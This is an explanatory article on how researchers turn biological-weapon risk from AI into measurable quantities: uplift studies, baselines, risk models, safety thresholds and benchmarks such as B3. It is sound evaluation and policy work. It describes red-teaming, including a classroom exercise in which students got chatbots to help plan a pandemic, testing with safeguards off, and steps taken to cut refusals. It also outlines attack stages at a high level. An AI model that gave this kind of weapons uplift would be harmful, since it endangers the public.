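# Turning Abstract AI Risks into Measurements: The Case of Biological-Weapon Uplift

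## What has to be specified before a risk can be measured

A biological weapon is a living organism, or a toxin taken from one, used deliberately to cause disease or death. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from very large collections of text, including scientific papers, and can explain laboratory biology to anyone who asks. Since 2023, AI companies, academic groups and government institutes have tried to find out whether these models make biological weapons easier to build, and what to do about a model that does.

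People usually state the risk as "AI could help someone make a biological weapon". That may well be true, but it is too vague to test. Even trivial help, such as correcting an attacker's spelling, would count, and no experiment could rule out every kind of help from every model to every person. To measure the risk, a researcher has to specify who the person is, what they are trying to do, which model they have, what they would have managed without it, how to score the outcome, and what score would lead anyone to act differently. Many disputes about the evidence are about one of these choices.

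### Why biology became the standard case

Some pathogens spread from person to person, so a single release could in principle infect far more people than the attacker could reach directly. Yet real attacks are too rare for anyone to detect a rise in risk by counting them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026) points out that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, although the country produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. People with the skill seldom have the motive. The evidence therefore has to come from before any attack, from tests of what models can do and what people can do with them.

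Biology is also a field in which companies already run tests. When OpenAI revised its rules for dangerous capabilities in 2025, it decided to track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Biological risk counts as measurable partly because outside groups have built tests for it. SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit, describes in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* how it examined an OpenAI model before launch, using fixed sets of questions and longer tasks that the model carried out itself. OpenAI has a separate research category for dangers it cannot yet evaluate well. The amount of testing in biology is therefore a poor guide to how biology ranks among the risks of AI.

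### Two early attempts

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports an exercise from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups, each of three or four non-scientist students and instructors, had one hour to try to get GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several other chatbots to guide them through planning a deliberate pandemic. The paper is based on what the groups reported at the end. It describes the work as "a qualitative classroom exercise", without replicate prompts or detailed records.

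The exercise also had no control group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in a study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Nobody gave similar students an hour with only a search engine, and the students with chatbots could also search the web on their own devices. The exercise can therefore show that chatbots gave certain answers, but not that they helped, because helping means getting the students further than they would have got otherwise. It was a reasonable argument for doing a proper study.

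In December 2023, *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism threat models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued for replacing demonstrations with numbers because expert probing was slow and expensive and models changed within weeks. The post proposed a standing set of tests with separate scores for what a model can do in biology with both civil and military uses and for how well its safeguards hold. It also suggested treating capability as a cost that a model may lower, rather than as something an attacker either has or lacks. Later studies of "uplift" rest on much the same idea.

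### From a harm to a score

Social scientists have long had to measure concepts that, like AI risk, nobody can observe directly, such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt their method to AI systems. A researcher starts with a loose concept and narrows it to an explicit definition, which has to name indicators, variables that represent the observable parts of the concept. The researcher then develops instruments (tasks, scoring rules and instructions to graders) and applies them to produce a measurement.

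Two terms from this tradition recur in the literature on biological risk. The construct is the property that the designers of a test want to measure, as opposed to the score the test yields. Operationalisation means the rules that turn an abstract concept into something people can observe and score. (Wallach and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for building the instruments, and call the work of definition "systematization".)

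For biological weapons, the chain might run as follows. The harm is deaths from an attack. The construct is the extra ability an untrained person gets from a model. The indicator is the share of untrained people who complete a set laboratory task, and the instruments are the task itself, a time limit and a grading sheet. The score might be 30 people out of 100. The decision is whether the developer adds safeguards before release. Each link leaves something out, most obviously the difference between completing a harmless exercise and killing someone.

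Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a loose concept to a measurement instrument. In biology, that would mean presenting a set of hard questions as a test of biological risk without explaining how a right answer leads to harm. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues similarly argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that anyone who wants to know whether an AI model could increase biological risk first needs a sound threat model, an account of how the increase would come about. Keeping the definition separate from the scoring lets a virologist or a civil servant object to the definition without reading any code, and lets two laboratories with different results check whether they were measuring the same thing.

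### Filling in the sentence

**The actor.** OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes two kinds of people: those with minimal expertise who might recreate a known threat, and highly skilled people who might use a model's help to build a weapon. Most of the debate concerns people with little skill. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports full agreement that developers should measure the effect on this group, and on no other. Researchers usually call these people novices, meaning that they have little or no training in the relevant laboratory work, but studies define the term differently. The MIT students had no relevant technical background. For their biology group, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject,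 and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. A result for one of these groups need not hold for the other, because a biology course may help someone know what to ask a chatbot and may also let them find half the answer with a search engine.

**The task.** "Make a biological weapon" covers a sequence of stages that researchers call an attack pathway, from intention through acquiring materials and producing the agent to releasing it. A test usually covers only part of this pathway, and help with one stage is of little use to a person who is stuck at the next. Some stages require facts that anyone can look up, while others require tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing, such as recognizing by sight that cells in a dish are unhealthy. A written plan shows little of this skill, and a trial in a wet lab, where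 people do physical biological work, shows more. Both are stand-ins for the real task, because researchers must not let participants carry out an attack. Gupta and colleagues had specialists rate written plans that nobody executed, and they list this as the most basic limit of their study.

Before measuring a risk, evaluators have to specify the type of model and whether its safeguards are on. Language models answer questions in words, while biological design tools, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predict protein structures or design new proteins. A layperson can do much less with these tools. Even the Transformer article's writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, found AlphaFold's output hard to use. Tests of chatbots therefore reveal little about biological design tools. Safeguards matter as much as the type of model. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user gets, while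 a test without them shows what is available to someone who gets past them, or to anyone if the model's parameters become public. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues for publishing both results because either one alone is misleading, and finds that companies rarely test both versions.

Gupta and colleagues set their rule for what counts as a "material" difference before collecting data. Specialists rated each stage of the participants' plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing which plans came from participants with the model. A difference was material only if it passed a statistical test at the 5% level, after correction for the number of comparisons, and amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale (ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%). It also had to appear both when participants wrote a plan with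 the model from the start and when they used the model to improve an existing plan. Fixing the rule in advance stops researchers from picking a convenient one afterwards. But a rule with this many conditions will miss some real effects, especially in small groups, so a negative result is weaker evidence of no effect than it may appear.

Company rules tend to be vaguer. The Frontier Model Forum observes that companies describe the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and leave its size to judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on how far they state the risk they will tolerate in terms that outsiders can verify, and all of them scored below 25%. Companies also sometimes act without a clear result. OpenAI explained in its safety report *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice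 cause severe biological harm, but switched on the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

With every blank filled in, the opening sentence might read:

> Are people with one university biology course and no degree in the field more likely to complete an assigned laboratory task within a month if they have model M, with its safeguards off, than if they have only a search engine? Is the difference in completion rates at least ten percentage points, the threshold at which the developer has promised to add safeguards? Graders who do not know which tool each person had judge whether the task was completed.

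This is a much smaller claim than the original. It is also one that could turn out false.

### Uplift, and what to compare with

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. The baseline is the performance, or the level of risk, without the model. Two common measures of uplift are the absolute difference and the ratio. If 20 of 100 novices finish a task with the internet and 30 of 100 finish it with the model, the absolute difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5.

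The ratio and the difference can rank tasks in opposite orders. On a harder task, the success rate might rise from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. The ratio is then 3, twice that of the easier task, but the difference is only 2 percentage points. If 1,000 people tried each task, the model would add 100 successes on the easier one and 20 on the harder one, so a ratio is nearly useless without its baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms. Its example is that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

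The choice of baseline can change the size of the answer or even reverse it. The table below uses invented numbers. In each row, 25 of 100 novices succeed with the new model, and the developer acts if the difference from the baseline reaches ten percentage points.

| What the comparison group has | Successes per 100 | Difference | Ratio | Does the developer act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 5 | 20 points | 5.0 | Yes |
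| The internet today, without chatbots | 13 | 12 points | 1.9 | Yes |
| Another released model | 24 | 1 point | 1.04 | No |

Published approaches use different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's policy used the online resources available in 2023, and Amazon's used publicly available research and tools, according to the wording the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025. OpenAI's baseline may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk with no language models in use as its baseline and estimates it largely from historical cases.

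Fixing the baseline to a particular year avoids what the Frontier Model Forum calls a "shifting goalpost": if the baseline improves along with the models, each new model may seem to add little even as absolute capability rises. But the Forum also doubts that a fixed year can work in the long run, because the world around the model changes. A fixed year is also hard to reproduce, since experimenters can take chatbots away from a control group but can't restore the web of 2021. Using "the internet today" as the baseline doesn't exclude AI either, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. Gupta and colleagues specified a "traditional search engine", and any study that does this has to make sure that participants really get one.

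The argument for comparing a model with another released model is that a company does little good by restricting an ability that anyone can already get elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter: if such a model offers only what is already cheap and accessible, its release adds little risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already available from other models and sources. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to their competitors' models.

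Williams and colleagues raise good objections to comparing a model's risk with that of rivals' models. A company can barely assess its own model, let alone a rival's. A second model leaves the total risk unchanged only if the number of people with access makes no difference and people cannot do more harm with both models than with either alone. They add that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the comparison outright for successive open-weight releases, calling it a "slippery slope".

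If success starts at 5 per 100, as in the table's first row, and five models appear in turn, each adding 4 points to the best one already out, success rises to 9, 13, 17, 21 and then 25 per 100. No single release reaches the rule's ten-point threshold, but together the five add 20 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this pattern, in which each model may appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. A comparison with 2021 shows the total change since then, while a comparison with a rival's model shows how much one more release would add. A developer could report both, but quoting one as if it were the other would be misleading.

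### When a score means what it seems to mean

A fully specified measure can still lack construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the property its designers set out to measure. One of the supporting indicators in the Amazon study shows how this can happen. To assess whether the model gave practical scientific instruction, Gupta and colleagues counted a conversation as instructional if at least one reply contained both a word of instruction, such as "procedure" or "steps", and a technical word, such as "gram" or "liter", a criterion that a bread recipe would also meet. In all four weapon categories, about 96 to 98% of the plans written with the model met the criterion, which suggests that the indicator was detecting ordinary chatbot prose. The study based its main conclusion on the specialists' ratings, which come much closer to measuring the intended property.

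External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the study. Volunteers given an invented attacker's life story and a deadline differ from a real attacker, at least in persistence. Tests of models have the same weakness. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* warns that good performance on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) does not always mean reliable performance in the real world.

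Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts an outcome outside the test that should be related to the concept being measured. A driving test has predictive validity if people who pass have fewer accidents. For biological weapons, the natural outcome to predict is attacks, but there have been too few to check any score against. Researchers can check only intermediate steps, such as whether models that score higher on written questions also help novices more in a laboratory.

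### Three families of measures

Capability measures record what a model can do by itself, such as answering hard questions, finding the error in an experiment or carrying out a task on a computer. They are quick to repeat for each new model, but they leave out the person, who has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and then do the physical work. They can also stop distinguishing between models once scores are nearly perfect, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

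Measures of human behaviour come from trials, which compare what people achieve with and without a model, and from records of what users attempt with released systems. Trials are slow, so a newer model has often replaced the one tested by the time the results appear. Trial participants are also not attackers. Records of use do reflect real intentions, but they cover only use that someone can observe. If a person runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer cannot see what they do with it.

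Measures of distribution cover how many people can get a capability, at what price and with what safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argues that language models matter mainly in this way, because they give more people access to abilities that already exist. But a count of downloads does not show how good the model is at biology or whether anyone who has it wants to do harm. A highly capable model that never leaves its developer's servers would rank above a mediocre model on a million laptops for capability, but below it for distribution.

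None of the three gives the chance of an attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that even a worrying result on a capability test does not show how far the overall risk would rise. To estimate that, someone has to break an attack into stages and put a probability on each.

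## Risk models: breaking an attack into probabilities

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem, because reactor meltdowns were too rare to estimate their probability by counting them. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, instead split the path to a meltdown into smaller failures, put a probability on each, and combined them into one figure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as an inspiration for current work on AI. An AI risk model is a calculation of the harm people might cause with an AI system, based on what the system can do. The analogy with reactors is limited, because researchers can't observe thousands of attempted biological attacks the way engineers can test a valve thousands of times.

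### Attempts, success and harm

The usual formula has three terms:

> expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt

As an invented example, suppose ten people attempt an attack each year, each attempt has a 1 in 4,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected harm is then 2.5 deaths a year. Almost every year would have no deaths, but about once every 400 years an attack would kill 1,000 people.

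An AI model could affect any of the three terms by encouraging more people to try, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making a successful attack deadlier. Tests of biological knowledge or laboratory skill are mainly relevant to the probability of success.

If an attacker has to complete every stage of a pathway, the probability of success is the product of the stage probabilities. Each probability has to be conditional, meaning the chance that someone who has completed all the earlier stages also completes this one. Using unconditional probabilities instead can produce very large errors. Suppose one person in ten can do all three laboratory stages of a task and the other nine can do none of them. Each stage on its own has a success rate of 0.1, and multiplying the three gives 0.001. The true rate is 0.1, because anyone who completes the first stage also completes the other two.

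Sometimes an attacker has several routes through a stage and needs only one to work. The chance that at least one works is one minus the product of each route's chance of failure. With two routes that each work one time in ten, that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. This assumes the routes fail independently. If both tend to fail because the attacker lacks the same skill, the second route adds little to the chance of success.

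The next example also uses invented numbers. An attack has five stages, and an attacker must complete all of them. Two stages are informational, where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one. The other three are physical, where the obstacle is practical work, and the attacker has a 10% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing the whole attack is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.00025.

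| Change (invented numbers) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00025 | 1 |
| Both informational stages rise from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.00081 | 3.2 times |
| One physical stage rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.001 | 4 times |
| One physical stage gains a second route, also at 0.1 | 0.000475 | 1.9 times |
| Informational stages at 0.9 and one physical stage at 0.4 | 0.00324 | 13 times |

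In this example, a chatbot that improved only the two informational stages could raise the chance of success at most fourfold, because each already has a 0.5 probability of success. Making all three physical stages certain to succeed would raise the chance a thousandfold.

Sceptics often use this kind of arithmetic. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if an attack has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, all seven will succeed less than 1% of the time. She argues that AI helps mainly with research and planning, while most of the steps are physical, so an unskilled attacker's overall odds will stay extremely low.

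She may well be right about the odds, but a low probability is not the same as a low risk. With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the better informational stages in the table raise expected deaths from 2.5 to 8.1 a year, although each attempt still has less than a 0.1% chance of success. If the same AI model also tripled the number of attempts, the figure would be 24.3, nearly ten times the original. (It would be lower if the newcomers were less able than the people who were already trying.)

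### Six steps from test scores to risk

Invented numbers are easy to come by. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, propose a way to get defensible ones. They have tried it in depth only on cyber attacks. It has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** The researchers combine types of attacker, target and method. For cyber attacks this gave 560 combinations, from which they kept those that were plausible, resembled past attacks or showed a distinct way in which AI might help.
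2. **Build a risk model for each scenario.** It contains the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of getting through each stage, and the damage per success.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** A specialist reviews the values for a world without AI. To find out whether this review worked, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three.
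4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** These are usually benchmarks. A suitable benchmark is unsaturated (the best models still score well below the maximum), has the research community's acceptance, and contains tasks that resemble the stage in question.
5. **Estimate uplift.** A panel of specialists answers questions of the form: if this were the hardest benchmark task an AI model could reliably solve, how likely would an attacker with that model be to get through this stage? About five tasks of increasing difficulty give a curve from benchmark score to probability.
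6. **Combine the estimates.** In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each quantity from the range that the specialists thought plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is. Each draw uses one specialist's answers throughout, so that a pessimist's high estimates stay together.

Step 5 is the weakest because the curve that converts a measured benchmark score into a probability is based on opinion. Collecting those opinions is also slow. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field of attack, and Murray and colleagues suspect that biology has fewer such people than computer security does. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), used a panel of nine specialists for a single scenario. To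 produce more estimates, it tried using language models in place of specialists, with one specialist checking for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues warn that this may be circular, because the systems estimating the risk are of the same kind as the systems posing it.

### A bioterrorism model with numbers

Luca Righetti's report for GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) does put numbers on a biological risk, though a narrow one: an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Attacks by states need a separate analysis, as do attacks with agents such as anthrax. The risk model has six quantities:

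- how many people there are of a given type;
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
- what share would be caught or stopped;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely an attack is to "take off" as an epidemic; and
- how many people would then die.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, about 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and about 200 million others.

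He then imagines a future AI system that coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan an attack. He assumes that it adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and that nobody has added new safeguards. Six subject specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting, reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The brackets in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, meaning that the person giving the estimate sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

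| | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti estimates that a system that also helped people discover dangerous new viruses would raise expected deaths to 50,000 a year, with a range of 3,000 to 984,000.

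Much of the increase comes from the science graduates. Righetti assumes that 1% of them, or 200,000 people, could make such a virus today, and that 11%, or 2.2 million, could do so with the AI system. Across all three groups, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because the newly capable people are less inclined to try. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 per million biologists and 0.03 per million science graduates would try each year.

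He also assumes that the AI system would double the share of people who try, both among the graduates and among the 200 million others. Without that doubling, the report's central values give an increase in risk about half as large. A laboratory trial with volunteers cannot test this assumption about motive.

Righetti's ranges for the two situations overlap, but the comparison between them is more reliable than either figure by itself because much of the uncertainty is common to both. Someone who thinks an attack has a 10% chance of taking off, rather than the 20% Righetti assumes, would halve both figures and still find a sevenfold increase. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the AI system makes no clear difference.

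The death figures are medians, so half of the simulations gave a higher number. A decision based on expected harm requires the mean, which is far higher because a few simulations gave very high death tolls. A log-normal curve, which is lopsided with a long upper tail, roughly fits the published percentiles. If the results follow that curve, the mean is about four times the median in both situations.

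The reviewers' estimates were close to Righetti's on the baseline and somewhat lower on the effect of AI. The biggest disagreement is over the worst case, where his 95th percentile is 13% a year and theirs is 3.3%. The table probably understates how much the reviewers disagreed with each other, because each of their figures is the median of eleven answers. They had also been reading Righetti's analysis, so their agreement with him is weak confirmation. He notes that experts can reach vastly different conclusions from similar risk models, citing Bunn (2006) and Mueller (2009) on nuclear terrorism as an example.

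### Why cyber attacks have figures and biology has no threshold

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) applies SaferAI's approach to cyber attacks and biology to look for a common floor, a minimum level of danger at which every AI company would have to strengthen its safeguards. It gives illustrative figures and proposes a floor for cyber attacks, but does neither for biology.

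Cyber attacks happen every day, so a risk model can start from the damage they already do. The paper uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It also uses a test of a full attack, in which an AI model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. From these figures, Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in damage.

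They acknowledge that the estimate is rough. They chose the attack volumes, many of the success rates, and the multipliers for different kinds of release themselves. They adjusted the baseline so that ten types of attack would add up to $500 billion, and they left out the simulation step. They also ignored how AI helps defenders. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing and other low-skill attacks, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. If defensive AI cancelled out all of that, about $18 billion would remain.

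The floor they propose does not depend on the dollar figure. A company would have to act once its model completed the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and test set-up fixed in advance. To stop one lucky run from triggering the rule, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for that rate to be above zero. But the lower end of the interval they specify (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero as soon as a single run succeeds, so one lucky run would still trigger the rule.

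For biology, they divide an attack into six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. Lack of information is the main barrier only at ideation. At the others, attackers mostly need materials, practical skill or a way past controls. Acquisition and delivery can each be done in more than one way, so the authors warn that giving either a single small probability would understate the chance of success.

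They then looked for a biological test that could serve the same purpose as the simulated network. It had to be unsaturated, be accepted across companies, and cover the full pathway. They found none, as this selection from their assessment shows.

| Test | Unsaturated? | Validated? | Full pathway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack (cyber) | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Virology Capabilities Test, questions on practical laboratory problems | Yes | Yes | No |
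| Long written questions about planning an attack | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts | Not applicable | Partly | Nearly |

Anthropic's trials come closest in coverage, but other companies do not run them and outsiders cannot repeat them. Anterola and colleagues found no dedicated test for delivery.

They also could not check a biological risk model against past attacks. In computer security, a bad estimate of how often attackers get through some stage will eventually conflict with breach reports. There have been too few biological attacks to expose bad estimates this way. Nobody has observed the success rate for a full pathway, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Specialists can refine their estimates by debating them, but they can't correct them with data. Righetti could still publish figures because he was estimating a risk and gave wide ranges,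 whereas a minimum standard for every company has to be something an auditor can verify.

Anterola and colleagues describe a possible biological floor, but nobody has yet collected the estimates it requires. Specialists would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the probability of success had risen by more than a factor fixed in advance, such as two, and the uplift was concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery.

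In their formula, doubling the probability of any stage doubles the overall probability. In the invented example above, better information alone more than tripled the chance of success. The formula therefore does not support their reason for the last condition, which is that gains at the other stages would leave the overall probability unchanged. A better reason to watch the physical stages is that they have the most room to improve.

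### Measuring speed instead of harm

The same paper takes a different approach to automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Nothing like it has happened before, and the authors think nobody can yet model how it might cause harm, so they measure the rate of progress instead. A company would reach the floor if its models improved at five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

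The number five comes from the companies' own rules. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for "several months". Anthropic's is double the usual rate, which the authors take to mean for a year. If "several" means three, the two thresholds are equivalent. Three months at five times the usual pace produce fifteen months of progress, twelve more than normal, and a year at double the pace also produces twelve extra months.

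The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 16 points lower 134 days earlier, so the rate of progress was about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, based on two older Claude models, was about 16 points a year. This 2.66-fold speedup is well below the floor.

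Anyone with the scores and release dates can repeat this calculation, and it needs no estimate of attempts, success or harm. But it doesn't show how dangerous the progress is or whether AI caused it, since a sudden increase in computing power could have the same effect. A similar rule for biology could use how fast models improve on virology questions, but it would reveal very little about the physical stages.

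### Exposed assumptions and false precision

The best argument for risk models is that they make people write down their assumptions. Righetti's assumption about motive, for example, is listed in a table, and readers can enter their own values in an online version of the calculation. A warning of a "significant" increase in risk gives critics much less to examine. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that modellers can also learn from their mistakes. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the statistics show no change, they know they have to revise it.

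This kind of correction hardly works in biology. Righetti's two central estimates of the chance of an epidemic attack are 0.15% and 1.0% a year. The chance of ten years without such an attack is 98.5% on the lower estimate and 90% on the higher one, so a decade without one would barely help us choose between them. It would be stronger evidence against his upper limit of 13% a year, which implies only about a 25% chance of such a decade.

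Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model shows where evidence is missing and which stages hold attackers back, even before anyone assigns probabilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the path from a capable AI model through the release of a weapon to mass injury without giving any probabilities. This avoids spurious precision, but a company cannot use the map to work out whether a new AI model makes an attack 10% more likely or ten times more likely, which the company presumably needs to know before deciding what to spend on safeguards.

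The main argument against risk models is that they make guesses look like measurements. Errors multiply along with the probabilities. If a specialist overestimates the probability of each of five stages by half, the product is about 7.6 times the correct value. Dividing the attack into narrower stages doesn't necessarily help. Narrower stages are easier to match to a benchmark, but specialists may have different routes in mind when they estimate them, and the combined figure may then describe no attack that could actually happen. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that fine detail with poor data can give a "false sense of accuracy".

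Dependence between the quantities makes this worse. A risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current risk models treat the parameters as independent. That assumption is hard to defend for AI, since a language model that gets better at one stage of an attack has probably got better at several. The number of attempts may also depend on the probability of success, because people are more likely to try something they expect to work. The SaferAI method does not yet account for that.

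Risk models also tend to underestimate the total risk, because they cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include. Several workshop participants therefore regarded current estimates as lower bounds. A lower bound may be enough for deciding which of two safeguards to build first, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe, where the worst plausible case matters more.

Jackson and colleagues recommend running several risk models with different structures, as climate scientists do, and checking where their results agree. Two models might give very different estimates of deaths but still rank the possible safeguards in the same order, which would be useful to know. However, models that all rely on the same few specialists or the same benchmark could easily produce the same wrong result.

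## Tests of the model alone: benchmarks and expert probing

To estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, specialists need evidence of what the model can do. The cheapest way to get it is to test the model by itself, with benchmarks or expert probing. In expert probing, better known as red teaming, specialists talk to the model freely and look for dangerous answers.

### Turning a threat into questions

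Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, describe how they turned a threat into a list of questions. Their Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) covers attacks with bacteria only. It starts from a hierarchy with four levels:

- 9 categories, the broad activities in an attack, such as acquisition, production and delivery;
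- 27 elements, the main parts of each category;
- 117 tasks, the specific things an attacker would have to do or would benefit from doing; and
- 1,361 queries, the questions an attacker might ask in order to complete a task.

For example, one task is to identify weapons that fit a group's goals and abilities, and one query within that task is about which weapons of mass destruction terrorist groups have favoured in the past.

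Ten biosecurity specialists commented on the categories and elements and listed the tasks. Seven specialists then wrote 2,991 queries together with eight people who had little or no technical biology background, so that the list would include questions a beginner might ask. The researchers dropped queries that anyone could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside questions about terrorism in general. They restricted the full task list to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint.

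The hierarchy addresses a weakness of long, unsorted lists of questions. A model that fails 75% of the questions gets a low score, but it could still give real help with a task if the 25% it gets right cover everything that task requires. A score can also overstate progress. If twenty questions all depend on the same piece of knowledge, one improvement in the model looks like twenty. Sorting the results by task makes both problems visible. A single overall score would still depend on how many queries each category contains. Acquisition and production account for 40% of the queries and "attack enhancement" for 2%, but these shares don't measure how much each category matters to an attacker.

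Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody on the project has ever planned a biological attack. A real attacker might think of a route that the question writers missed, so the team recommends using benchmarks together with red teaming.

### Marking the answers

The team turned the queries into prompts and kept 1,010 that a person with a search engine could not easily answer. These prompts call for long written answers, which specialists have to read. In the third paper of the series, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) report a trial run on an unnamed open-weight model. After they took steps to reduce refusals, the model declined about 8% of the prompts. Fifteen specialists in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations rated 942 answers on five scales. The three main scales, for accuracy, completeness and hazard to the public, run from 0 to 10.

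| Rating | Answers rated 6 or more | Answers rated 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Most of this model's accurate answers were too incomplete or too innocuous to worry the specialists. A multiple-choice test would not have shown this, because it records only whether an answer is right, and on accuracy alone the model would look alarming.

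The researchers treat a good answer as a sign of uplift because they had already checked that a search engine did not easily provide one. However, one reason they kept prompts was that finding the full answer by search might take several hours. For a patient attacker, a good answer to such a prompt saves only those hours.

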